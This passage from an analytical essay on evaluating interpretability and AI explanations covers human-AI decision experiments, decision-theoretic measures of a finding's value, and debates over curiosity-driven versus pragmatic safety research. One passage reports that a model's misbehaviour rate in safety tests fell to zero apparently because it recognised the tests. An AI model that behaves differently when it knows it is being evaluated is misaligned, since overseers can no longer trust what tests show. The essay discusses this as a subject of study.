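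The random heatmaps conveyed nothing true about how the classifier worked, yet they produced about two thirds of the gain, apparently by making people agree with the classifier more often. Lai and Tan found that participants agreed with the classifier 73.4% of the time with random heatmaps and 78.7% with real ones.

A short calculation shows how far agreement alone can go. Suppose that someone follows the classifier on a share *t* of the reviews, and is as likely to follow it when it is wrong as when it is right. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, so

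accuracy = 0.87*t* + 0.13(1 − *t*)

If *t* is 0.787, accuracy is 0.71, close to the 0.725 scored by people with real heatmaps. They could therefore have achieved nearly all of their accuracy without being able to tell the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes. The two reported figures imply that they followed about 79% of the correct answers and about 74% of the mistakes.

Lai and Tan conclude that real heatmaps helped people beyond a placebo effect, because people were more accurate with them than with random ones. People did respond to the content, since they agreed with the classifier less often when the highlighted words were random. But by the same formula, the extra agreement with real heatmaps would raise accuracy by about 0.04, enough to account for their whole advantage over random ones. The results therefore give little reason to think that the real heatmaps taught people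 when to trust the classifier.

The formula also shows how much the benefit depends on the classifier's accuracy. If an explanation leads people to agree with an AI on 10 more reviews in every 100, they get about 7 more right when the AI is 87% accurate, no more right when it is 50% accurate, and 2 fewer right when it is 40% accurate. Participants who saw a random heatmap may have rightly come to think better of the classifier, but the heatmap gave them no evidence for it.

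Results from other groups in the experiment support this interpretation. People who saw a heatmap without the classifier's answer, and so had nothing to agree with, did only slightly better than people who saw just the review. Even that small gain may have come from the practice reviews. One participant reported looking for the words "my" and "I" because the practice review that used them most was fake.

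Lai and Tan also told some participants, falsely, that the classifier was only 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss. These participants still followed it more often than people who had heard nothing about its accuracy. When the researchers added that this meant it was correct 5 out of 10 times, agreement fell by about 10 percentage points and this increase largely disappeared.

### When the AI is no better than the person

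In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in earlier studies that reported a benefit from explanations, the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants, so letting it decide alone would have worked even better. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that neither could do well just by deferring to the other. The tasks were judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering questions from the American law school admission test.

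The control group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, a more demanding baseline than the one in the hotel experiment. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. The control group was right 89% of the time, better than either alone. When the researchers also highlighted the words that supported the recommendation, people were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation, even those one of the researchers wrote by hand, significantly improved on the control group's accuracy in any task.

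This average combines effects in opposite directions. On the beer reviews and the law questions, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people who saw the same kind of explanation did about 5 percentage points better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants could easily see most of the AI's mistakes about books, and so learned to rely on it less.

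Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people doubt the AI when it was more likely to be wrong. They used "adaptive" explanations, which highlighted the evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. People who doubted a recommendation still had to find the right answer themselves. People also had to catch the mistakes that the AI made with high confidence.

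Practice with feedback may help people more than another kind of highlighting. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the few studies that gave people feedback, those working with an AI tended to do better than either the AI or people alone, especially if they also saw explanations. Bansal and colleagues' participants also learned after each answer whether it was right, and they too outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but those who saw explanations did no better than the rest.

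### Two accounts of the difference

Guo and colleagues explain why the two experiments turned out differently by examining what information people's decisions lacked. In the hotel experiment, the decisions people made without explanations were worth only about 0.1 to an ideal agent, or roughly a fifth of the theoretic value, which left a lot of room for improvement. The heatmaps and similar reviews by themselves contained between about a quarter and two fifths of the missing information. For the beer and book reviews, all the explanations except that of the recommended answer for books added almost no information to people's decisions. The estimated gains in accuracy ranged from −0.02 to 0.01.

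Guo and colleagues say that their framework would have predicted this failure if applied before the study. That is plausible, but they did the calculation after the results were known, and for only two experiments. Their estimates for the hotel reviews also look too high. If 0.1 is a fifth of the theoretic value, the theoretic value is about 0.5. Half of the reviews were fake, so that value implies a ceiling close to perfect accuracy. The classifier, trained on 1,280 other reviews, was 87% accurate.

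A simpler account is that explanations make people follow the AI more often. Following it more often helps a great deal if the AI is right 87% of the time and the people are close to guessing, but hardly at all if the people and the AI are equally accurate. This account predicts the same pattern as the one based on information, at least for overall accuracy.

The random heatmaps help to separate the two. Participants could already read the whole review, so shading ten of its words at random told them nothing new about the review or the classifier. If people gained only by learning from the explanation, random heatmaps should have helped little. The result still fits Guo and colleagues' account, because behavioural value includes any improvement in people's decisions, whatever the cause. Here, people made better use of the classifier's answer, which they had been ignoring too often.

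A large behavioural value is therefore not evidence that people extracted anything from the explanation, even if it is a large share of the ceiling. To show that they did, researchers need to compare the explanation with an uninformative one that looks similar. The uninformative explanation would serve the same purpose as the random networks that Méloux and colleagues recommend for testing explanations of models.

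The choice of control group also matters. In the hotel experiment, people did slightly better with a one-line statement of the classifier's accuracy than with a heatmap. If that had been the baseline, the heatmaps would have shown no advantage. Bansal and colleagues' control group already had the AI's confidence in each answer, which is more useful still because it varies from case to case. Some of the difference between the two experiments may therefore come from how little the control group in the first one knew. (Lai and Tan did not test a heatmap together with the true accuracy, so the heatmap might have added something.)

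### Why ratings and easier tests mislead

People's opinions of explanations are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw handwritten adaptive explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The share was also higher with explanations for books (65% compared with 49%) and for the law questions (63% compared with 45%). None of the groups that saw these explanations was significantly more accurate than its control group. Bansal and colleagues did not test whether the differences in opinion were significant, because they had not planned to analyse the ratings.

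A 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. It found that people may prefer one explanation but make better decisions with another, and that testing explanations on an artificial task, such as asking people to guess the model's prediction, can lead to different conclusions from testing them on the real decision. On the study's nutrition task, people were right 46% of the time alone and 74% of the time with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by accepting all its recommendations.

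A person could learn to predict every answer the classifier gives about hotel reviews and still not know which 13% are wrong. Someone making a real decision may also treat the explanation as another reason to accept the recommendation.

This is a problem for anyone who uses forward simulation to show that an explanation is useful. It is less of a problem for belief-based evaluation in general, because researchers can ask about a belief that matters more for the decision, such as how likely the model is to be right this time. In Bansal and colleagues' coded sample of comments, 138 people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 of them said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they had used the highlighting to read faster.

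### Measuring beliefs as well as decisions

None of this evidence directly shows how strongly better beliefs are associated with better decisions. The hotel experiment's results would not show whether explanations changed people's confidence without changing their answers. The meta-analyses can't fill the gap because they pool measures of task performance. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded from their update papers that measured only people's subjective experience of working with an AI.

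Lai and Tan measured one belief by asking participants afterwards roughly how many reviews they had judged correctly. About 42% chose the right range, 40% chose one that was too low and 18% chose one that was too high, so participants' decisions were a poor guide to what they believed about their own ability. This single question didn't measure what they thought about any particular review.

Few experiments, even recent ones, seem to record both a probability and a decision for each case. A 2025 experiment by Guo and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the umbrella example, tests their approach better than the reanalysis does, because they used the theory to design the explanation. SHAP, a common technique, scores how much each feature of a case contributed to the AI's prediction. Guo and colleagues adapted it to show how much each feature contributed to the part of the prediction's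 value that people's own decisions lacked. Crowd workers who saw both these scores and the ordinary SHAP scores reduced their errors more than those who saw only the ordinary scores or no scores.

This is encouraging evidence that explanations can help if they direct people to what they would otherwise miss. But the main result is again about decisions, so it doesn't show whether the crowd workers understood why the AI's prediction was informative or the new scores just prompted them to move towards it in the right cases.

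Repeating the hotel experiment with two extra questions could distinguish these possibilities. Before choosing an answer, participants would estimate how likely the review was to be fake and how likely the classifier was to be right about it. A merely persuasive explanation should raise their confidence in the classifier's correct and incorrect answers by similar amounts, while an informative one should raise it more when the classifier is right. If participants' estimates became more accurate but their answers did not, they would be having trouble applying what they had learned.

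### Teaching chess grandmasters

In the experiments above, people could see the AI's answer while they made their own decision, so they could improve without learning anything lasting. In the AlphaZero study, Schut and colleagues tested people after taking the answers away. They extracted concepts from the chess program's internal representations and found positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters chose moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves, and then chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

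This is the clearest attempt so far to measure whether people can learn something new from the inside of an AI system, which Bau calls empowerment. The players couldn't do better on the new positions by copying an answer from the screen. They were also experts, so they were unlikely to be learning ideas they could have found in any good chess book.

However, four players are a very small sample, and comparing their scores before and after teaching does not by itself show what they learned. They may have become used to the kind of position the researchers chose, or picked up AlphaZero's general style instead of a particular concept. Researchers could check this by having a second group study AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrate different concepts, then giving both groups the same final test. If the second group improved just as much, learning the particular concepts would not explain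 the first group's improvement.

The researchers counted a move as correct if it was the one AlphaZero preferred. This standard is reasonable because AlphaZero is a much stronger player than any human, but it doesn't directly measure what players believe. A grandmaster might choose the right move by trained instinct without being able to say what the position had in common with the earlier ones. To test players' understanding, the researchers could ask them which features of a position made the move good, then change one of those features and check whether they correctly predicted how AlphaZero's choice would change.

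## Research without a known use, and how much of it to do

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts could use them to choose better moves, so the researchers could score those moves. Other interpretability discoveries have no known use. These are the hardest case for action-based evaluation, because there is no decision to test them on. Rejecting all such work could mean missing the most important discoveries, but without some limit there would never be a reason to stop a project.

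### Breakthroughs without a theory of change

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this problem in a comment under Google DeepMind's post. He thought asking for a theory of change, a comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version of the argument, he claimed it is nearly impossible to identify in advance a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before working them out.

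These examples count against only one of the team's two demands, that a finding serve a goal chosen in advance. Newton and Darwin couldn't have named the eventual uses of their work, so it might have failed that demand. But they knew what they wanted to explain, and other people could check whether they had explained it, so their work would have met the other demand, that every finding pass a fair test. The examples are also selected with hindsight. Newton was curious about alchemy too, and spent years on it without success.

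Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind and is credited in the post as an influence, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" approaches, which reduce a problem bit by bit. Ngo then said he had conflated two complaints. The first was that some people in AI safety no longer try to make models safer and mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians. The second was that others do try, but as engineers, and he wanted more of them to work as scientists. He looks for research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success would be clear before people had to rely on it. He thought pragmatic interpretability was meant to be engineering but might drift into persuasion. Shah stood by his claim, but added that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

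Ngo and Shah could both be right about history. Suppose 100 incremental projects each produce one unit of benefit, while 99 of 100 exploratory projects produce nothing and the other produces 200 units. Nearly all the successful projects are incremental, but the exploratory projects produce twice as much benefit in total. If the one exploratory success had produced 50 units instead, the exploratory projects would have produced half as much as the incremental ones. Neither Ngo nor Shah estimates the size of these benefits, which we can't learn by counting successes.

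Another commenter agreed that curiosity drives science but pointed out that, until recently, it had also driven most progress in AI and so helped create the danger that safety researchers worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning put that project on hold in favour of measures that were easier to read. He admitted that such explanations are easy to find after the fact.

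Google DeepMind had anticipated the main objection in an appendix. The team accepts that basic science may have heavier tails, with a few projects bringing enormous benefits, and that strict deadlines may sacrifice some of those benefits. Its members disagree about how much weight to give this. The team describes the choice as one between exploring (trying options that might turn out better) and exploiting (using the best option found so far). It thinks working out which ideas are great is harder than persevering with one. Someone who spends two weeks on one approach to a hard problem and then tries another is still exploring the problem and hasn't given up on it.

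This answer works well if a short trial reveals something about a project's promise, but Ngo is concerned with projects where it doesn't. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* more than twenty years after he returned from his voyage on the Beagle, and two weeks of work would have revealed little about its eventual value. Under the appendix's rule, he could have continued for as long as he had new ideas or saw signs of progress. The deadline would then exclude very little, and the main text's stricter limit of one extension doesn't answer Ngo's objection.

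### When one finding is better for every purpose

Researchers can sometimes use decision theory to compare two findings without knowing what either is for. One signal is Blackwell more informative than another if an ideal agent does at least as well with the first as with the second, whatever the payoffs are. This holds when someone with the first signal could produce the second from it, perhaps by adding random noise.

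In the worked audit, where 30 of 100 models had bad training data, the readout fired on 80% of bad models and 20% of clean ones. Suppose a second, noisy readout fires on 70% of bad models and 30% of clean ones. Anyone with the original can reproduce these rates by rolling a die for each model and reversing the original's result on a six. The original is therefore at least as good as the noisy readout for any decision about bad training, including decisions that nobody has thought of. A third, cautious readout fires on only 40% of bad models but never on a clean one. The last two columns show how much each readout reduces total harm per 100 models, with the less serious mistake counting as 1 and the more serious as 5.

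| Readout | Fires on bad models | Fires on clean models | Harm avoided if a miss is more serious | Harm avoided if a false alarm is more serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% | 26 | 0 |
| Noisy | 70% | 30% | 4 | 0 |
| Cautious | 40% | 0% | 0 | 12 |

The original and cautious readouts have no Blackwell ranking. The original is better for a developer more worried about misses, and the cautious one for a developer more worried about false alarms. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which applies the same test to what people learn from working with an AI, treats the lack of a ranking as the correct result. In medicine, for example, the better source of information can depend on how likely a disease must be before a doctor treats it. Averaging over thresholds, as the Brier score does, would rank the two readouts, but only because someone has chosen how much weight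 each threshold gets.

Some interpretability findings can be ranked even when they have no known use. Knowing that a small model counts brackets by averaging is enough to work out that it will make mistakes on long lists, but the rule can't be recovered from the mistakes alone. For an ideal agent, knowing the rule is therefore at least as good as knowing about the mistakes, whatever the purpose. This supports Gao's preference for mechanisms over descriptions of behaviour, provided that both concern the same thing and the mechanism is correct.

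But when researchers choose between two projects, they can seldom derive one project's findings from the other's. Knowing how a model counts brackets, for example, wouldn't let anyone derive how it stores intermediate steps, or vice versa. The Blackwell order also doesn't account for how long each project would take, and it assumes that readers can work out everything that follows from a finding.

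### The worst case over all thresholds

To check the order directly, researchers would have to test infinitely many payoffs. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a shortcut for cases where the unknown has two possible values. Any payoff is then equivalent to a mixture of simple ones, each with a single threshold at which the best action changes. So if one signal is at least as good as another at every threshold between 0 and 1, it is at least as good for every decision.

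Guo and colleagues use these simple payoffs to define a "robust" value of explanation for cases where researchers don't know which payoff will apply. They calculate the value of the information at each threshold *t* and take the lowest:

robust value = min over *t* in [0, 1] of { *R*ₜ(*X*) − *R*ₜ(∅) }

As defined in the February 2026 preprint, this number is always zero. Whatever the evidence, the auditor can't do better than to flag every model at a threshold of 0 and pass every model at a threshold of 1. Information never improves the decision at either end, so the minimum over the whole range can't be above zero.

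Leaving out the two ends doesn't solve the problem. The original readout moves an auditor's belief to either 0.10 or 0.63, so it is worth nothing to anyone whose threshold is outside that range. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, even a perfect readout would be worth only 0.007 at a threshold of 0.01, and its value approaches zero as the threshold does.

Researchers therefore have to restrict the range of thresholds, and the robust value can depend heavily on where the range ends. On the same scale, the original readout has a robust value of 0.08 for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, but only 0.02 if the range extends to 0.6. A researcher who reports a robust value should also say which decisions the range leaves out. This is still easier than naming one decision, because researchers only have to say roughly how serious the two kinds of mistake might be.

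Guo and colleagues also suggest that researchers can use robust values to approximate the Blackwell order. But a signal's robust value is only its minimum across a range of thresholds, and a higher minimum isn't enough to show that one signal ranks above another. For thresholds from 0.25 to 0.6, the cautious readout has a robust value of 0.05 and the original has only 0.02, yet at a threshold of 0.25 the original is worth more than twice as much as the cautious one. To establish the order, researchers have to compare the two signals at each threshold, as the theorem requires.

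The problem affects an extension of the framework, not its main definitions. In the abstract of the ICML version, Guo and colleagues still value an explanation by the improvement it allows on "a specified decision task". Hullman says that the extension, which studies a whole class of decision problems, generalises "slightly" and that someone still has to choose the class.

### States that nobody has listed

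The Blackwell order and the robust value both let the payoffs vary but keep the list of possible states fixed, whereas basic research can change that list. Before researchers analysed the network that had learned clock arithmetic, someone might have listed two hypotheses, that it had memorised the answers or that it added and carried like a person. The network actually combined waves, which neither hypothesis described. An ideal agent with that list would have given the true explanation a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

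Adding "something else" to the list of hypotheses helps a little, because the agent can then reserve some probability for it and notice when the other hypotheses all predict badly. But the agent can't tell which action would be best if "something else" were true, so it can't calculate the value of finding out.

In the economics paper *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2016) models people who are unaware of some possible states. He defines a value of becoming aware of new possibilities and proves that, in his model, this value and the value of information add up to a constant. Information must therefore help least when new awareness would help most. If something similar holds for interpretability, a low value of information would be a poor reason to abandon a subject, since it might mean that researchers haven't yet thought of the right hypotheses.

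*The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can lead an agent to make a worse choice than he would have made without it, which can't happen to the ideal agent of the standard theory. Galanis's agent has accurate probabilities for everything he is aware of, but information can mislead him because he misunderstands what changes in his own awareness reveal.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a less formal example of why the list matters. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell to zero. A developer who had never considered that a model might recognise tests would have taken this as good news, and more tests of the same kind would only have made them more confident. According to Google DeepMind, people had theorised about such behaviour for many years but saw hardly any of it before 2025. That speculation had no immediate application, but it had put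 the right state on the list, so Anthropic's researchers had another explanation to check when the rate fell to zero.

A researcher can recognise this kind of value afterwards but can't calculate it beforehand, because that would require describing possibilities nobody has thought of yet. The best available substitute is probably a track record of how often similar research has revealed such possibilities, though it could mislead if the easy discoveries came first.

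### Keeping options open

Option value offers a partial way around the problem. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later, and it is valuable when people will know more by the time they have to decide. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) interprets the value of information in this way. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against the probability of the state. Someone who can choose the best action at every probability gets the highest line at each point, so their payoff curve can only bend upwards. Evidence that spreads beliefs out along this curve can't lower the average payoff, and it raises the average if it sometimes changes which action is best.

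The same reasoning applies to funding research in stages. Suppose a project has a one-in-ten chance of producing a benefit worth 60, and costs 11 in total. Paying for all of it at the start loses 5 on average. Now suppose the first stage costs 1 and reveals whether the project will succeed. A funder who pays the other 10 only if the project will succeed gains 4 on average, because nine times out of ten they lose only 1.

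This gives the DeepMind team a better argument for time-boxing than distrust of curiosity does, because the willingness to stop makes the gamble worthwhile. But the argument depends on how soon researchers can learn whether the project is promising. If the first stage costs 5 and the second 6, the average gain falls to 0.4. If researchers learn nothing until the project is finished, the option to stop is worthless and the project again loses 5 on average. For the kind of research Ngo has in mind, a two-week trial may be too short to reveal anything, and a funder would have to commit in advance to paying for several years.

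People who defend research for its option value don't have to name a particular use, but they do have to guess how likely some use is to appear and how much it would be worth. Otherwise they could justify any project, since almost any knowledge might turn out to be useful. They also have to consider timing, because a discovery that people could apply only after AGI arrives would not make its arrival safer.

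### Whether the field already does too much of it

Google DeepMind's advice to the next researcher depends on its belief that curiosity-driven work already gets more than its share of effort. The team expects this because many researchers find such work the most appealing.

The team acknowledges that its evidence of overcrowding is thin and calls it a fair objection that it may be wrong. Its impression is that most interpretability researchers favour curiosity-driven science over the pragmatic approach, but it is less sure how many are attempting complete reverse-engineering in practice. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda makes a different claim, that mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other research on making AI safe. Someone could accept that and still think the people who remain in interpretability should follow their curiosity.

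Ngo has nearly the opposite impression, but of a larger group. He worries that AI safety researchers as a whole have stopped looking for fundamental understanding, and mechanistic interpretability is one of only two parts of the field that seem robustly good to him. Curiosity-driven work could be too common among interpretability researchers and still too rare among safety researchers in general. A survey of what people are working on would help, but someone would still have to decide how to classify a project that begins in curiosity and ends with a practical test.

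The people making these claims also have incentives. Google DeepMind denies that its team became pragmatic to prove its usefulness to Google. It says that the team has a lot of autonomy, and that people outside the AGI companies, including Steinhardt, had already argued for a broadly similar approach. Their agreement shows that a person can reach this view without working at Google, but it is less useful as independent confirmation because the team also thanks them in the post for influencing it. A company can also affect research without giving orders, through the people it hires and the models it lets them use. The team mentions its access to leading models as an advantage in choosing projects, and another commenter thought the approach especially suited a large laboratory.

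Academic researchers also have incentives, such as the prestige of an elegant discovery. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says he left interpretability out of an earlier paper on unsolved problems in machine-learning safety because he was sceptical of it. In a comment on the DeepMind post, he thanked Nanda for changing course openly but called the outcome entirely foreseeable. He blamed the field's culture and urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship", with Olah as his example. He gave no evidence that admiration for Olah drew people in more than the promise of the work did. If admiration was the main draw, the popularity of a line of research is weak evidence of its value, and the same would be true of a pragmatic turn led by another well-known researcher.

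Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic makes it hard to divide the field into two camps, because it has investigated models before their release and also pursued more open-ended questions. The group had five members when the DeepMind post appeared. Google DeepMind describes it as picking an interesting question or a strange behaviour and trying everything on it, including features, probes, steering and prefilling, until the researchers work out what is going on. They can often turn the result into something useful, but Lindsey thinks they wouldn't have found it without playing around first.

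This is good evidence that useful work doesn't have to begin with a task. It is weaker evidence for Ngo's view, because the group studies the newest models at a company that needs to know whether they are safe to release. The group's curiosity leads it to subjects that are likely to have a use soon, and it gets results in months. Its success doesn't show how well the same habits would work on an old model, or on a question whose answer might matter in twenty years.

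### What history can show

Potts hesitates to dismiss any research area because he has seen fashions reverse so often. Natural language generation was once niche, and now it practically defines AI. Reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. He also lists fields once considered irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption and theoretical physics before the atomic bomb. He tells people who think engineering matters more than analysis that they should still hope someone else is working on the theory.

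Potts's list proves that confident dismissals can be wrong, but not how often they are, because it leaves out the obscure fields that stayed obscure. If one neglected field in five eventually becomes important, it would be sensible to support many of them. If the rate is one in a thousand, most of that support would be wasted, and Potts could still have written the same list. The atomic bomb is also a poor example for anyone who hopes that basic research will make the world safer.

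In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach and colleagues tried to measure the influence of interpretability research more systematically. They built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers around two leading conferences on language processing and surveyed 138 people in the field. They found that researchers in other areas often cited work on interpretability and analysis, and that many respondents considered it important and used its findings. But those findings had not driven the most influential papers from other areas, even though the papers cited them.

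This fits Shah's view of many modest contributions better than Ngo's view of rare breakthroughs. However, the conference papers date from 2018 to 2023, and six years is too short to show the slow breakthroughs that Ngo describes. Citations also measure influence on other researchers, who were mostly trying to build better language systems, so the study provides little evidence about safety. A more recent position paper on explainable AI, based on papers from leading machine-learning conferences and a survey of practitioners, concludes that explanations still rarely change how people work. It mainly covers what happens to explanations after researchers produce them, so it can't show whether less practical research would have done better.

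Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he would rely in the short term on large, varied teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

### How much time is left

The best mix depends on how long people will have to use what they discover. Suppose that ten teams each produce one unit of safety a year with current methods. A team can instead spend three years on basic research, producing nothing in the meantime, with a one-in-ten chance of finding a method that yields five units a year. If only that team could use the method, the research would be worthwhile only if AGI were more than ten and a half years away:

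0.1 × 4 × (*T* − 3) > 3, so *T* > 10.5

Here *T* is the number of years until AGI, 4 is the annual gain from the better method, and the 3 on the right is the work the team gives up. If the team publishes the method, all ten teams can use it, which makes the expected gain ten times as large. The research is then worth doing if AGI is more than 3.75 years away. A rule that makes sense for one team's own output can therefore lead the field to explore too little.

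Each extra exploring team adds less than the one before, since another team may already have succeeded. If every team has an independent idea with the same chance of success, none of the ten should explore when AGI is three years away, three should when it is four years away, and all ten should when it is five years away. These numbers are invented, and the tenth-best idea would really be much less promising than the first. But they show how a small disagreement about when AGI will arrive can produce a large one about how much exploratory research to do. As *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* acknowledges, it is hard to persuade people who think time is short to make a slow bet on benefits that nobody can specify.

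Google DeepMind's team grants that someone who expects future systems to be very different from today's may reasonably prefer more basic research on deep learning. The team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models, and that much interpretability work doesn't carry over to new kinds of model anyway. For people who want lasting results, it suggests topics that have stayed relevant for years across network designs, such as superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

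In the example with ten teams, if current methods and the new method both lost half their value on future systems, the break-even date wouldn't move. If only current methods lost half their value, it would move from three years and nine months to three years and four months. Uncertainty about future systems is therefore a reason to do basic research only if its results would keep more of their value on those systems than practical methods would. Gao expects they would.

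Another consideration Shah mentioned is how likely things already are to go well. He thinks the chance of success in a complicated situation usually follows an S-shaped curve, on which steady improvements help most in the middle. On one such curve, if the chance of a good outcome starts at 50%, a guaranteed modest improvement adds about 10 percentage points, while a one-in-ten gamble on an improvement ten times as large adds about 5 on average. If the chance starts at 2%, the modest improvement adds about 1 point and the gamble still adds about 5 on average. This is why Shah was surprised that Ngo, who has so little faith in incremental work, puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%.
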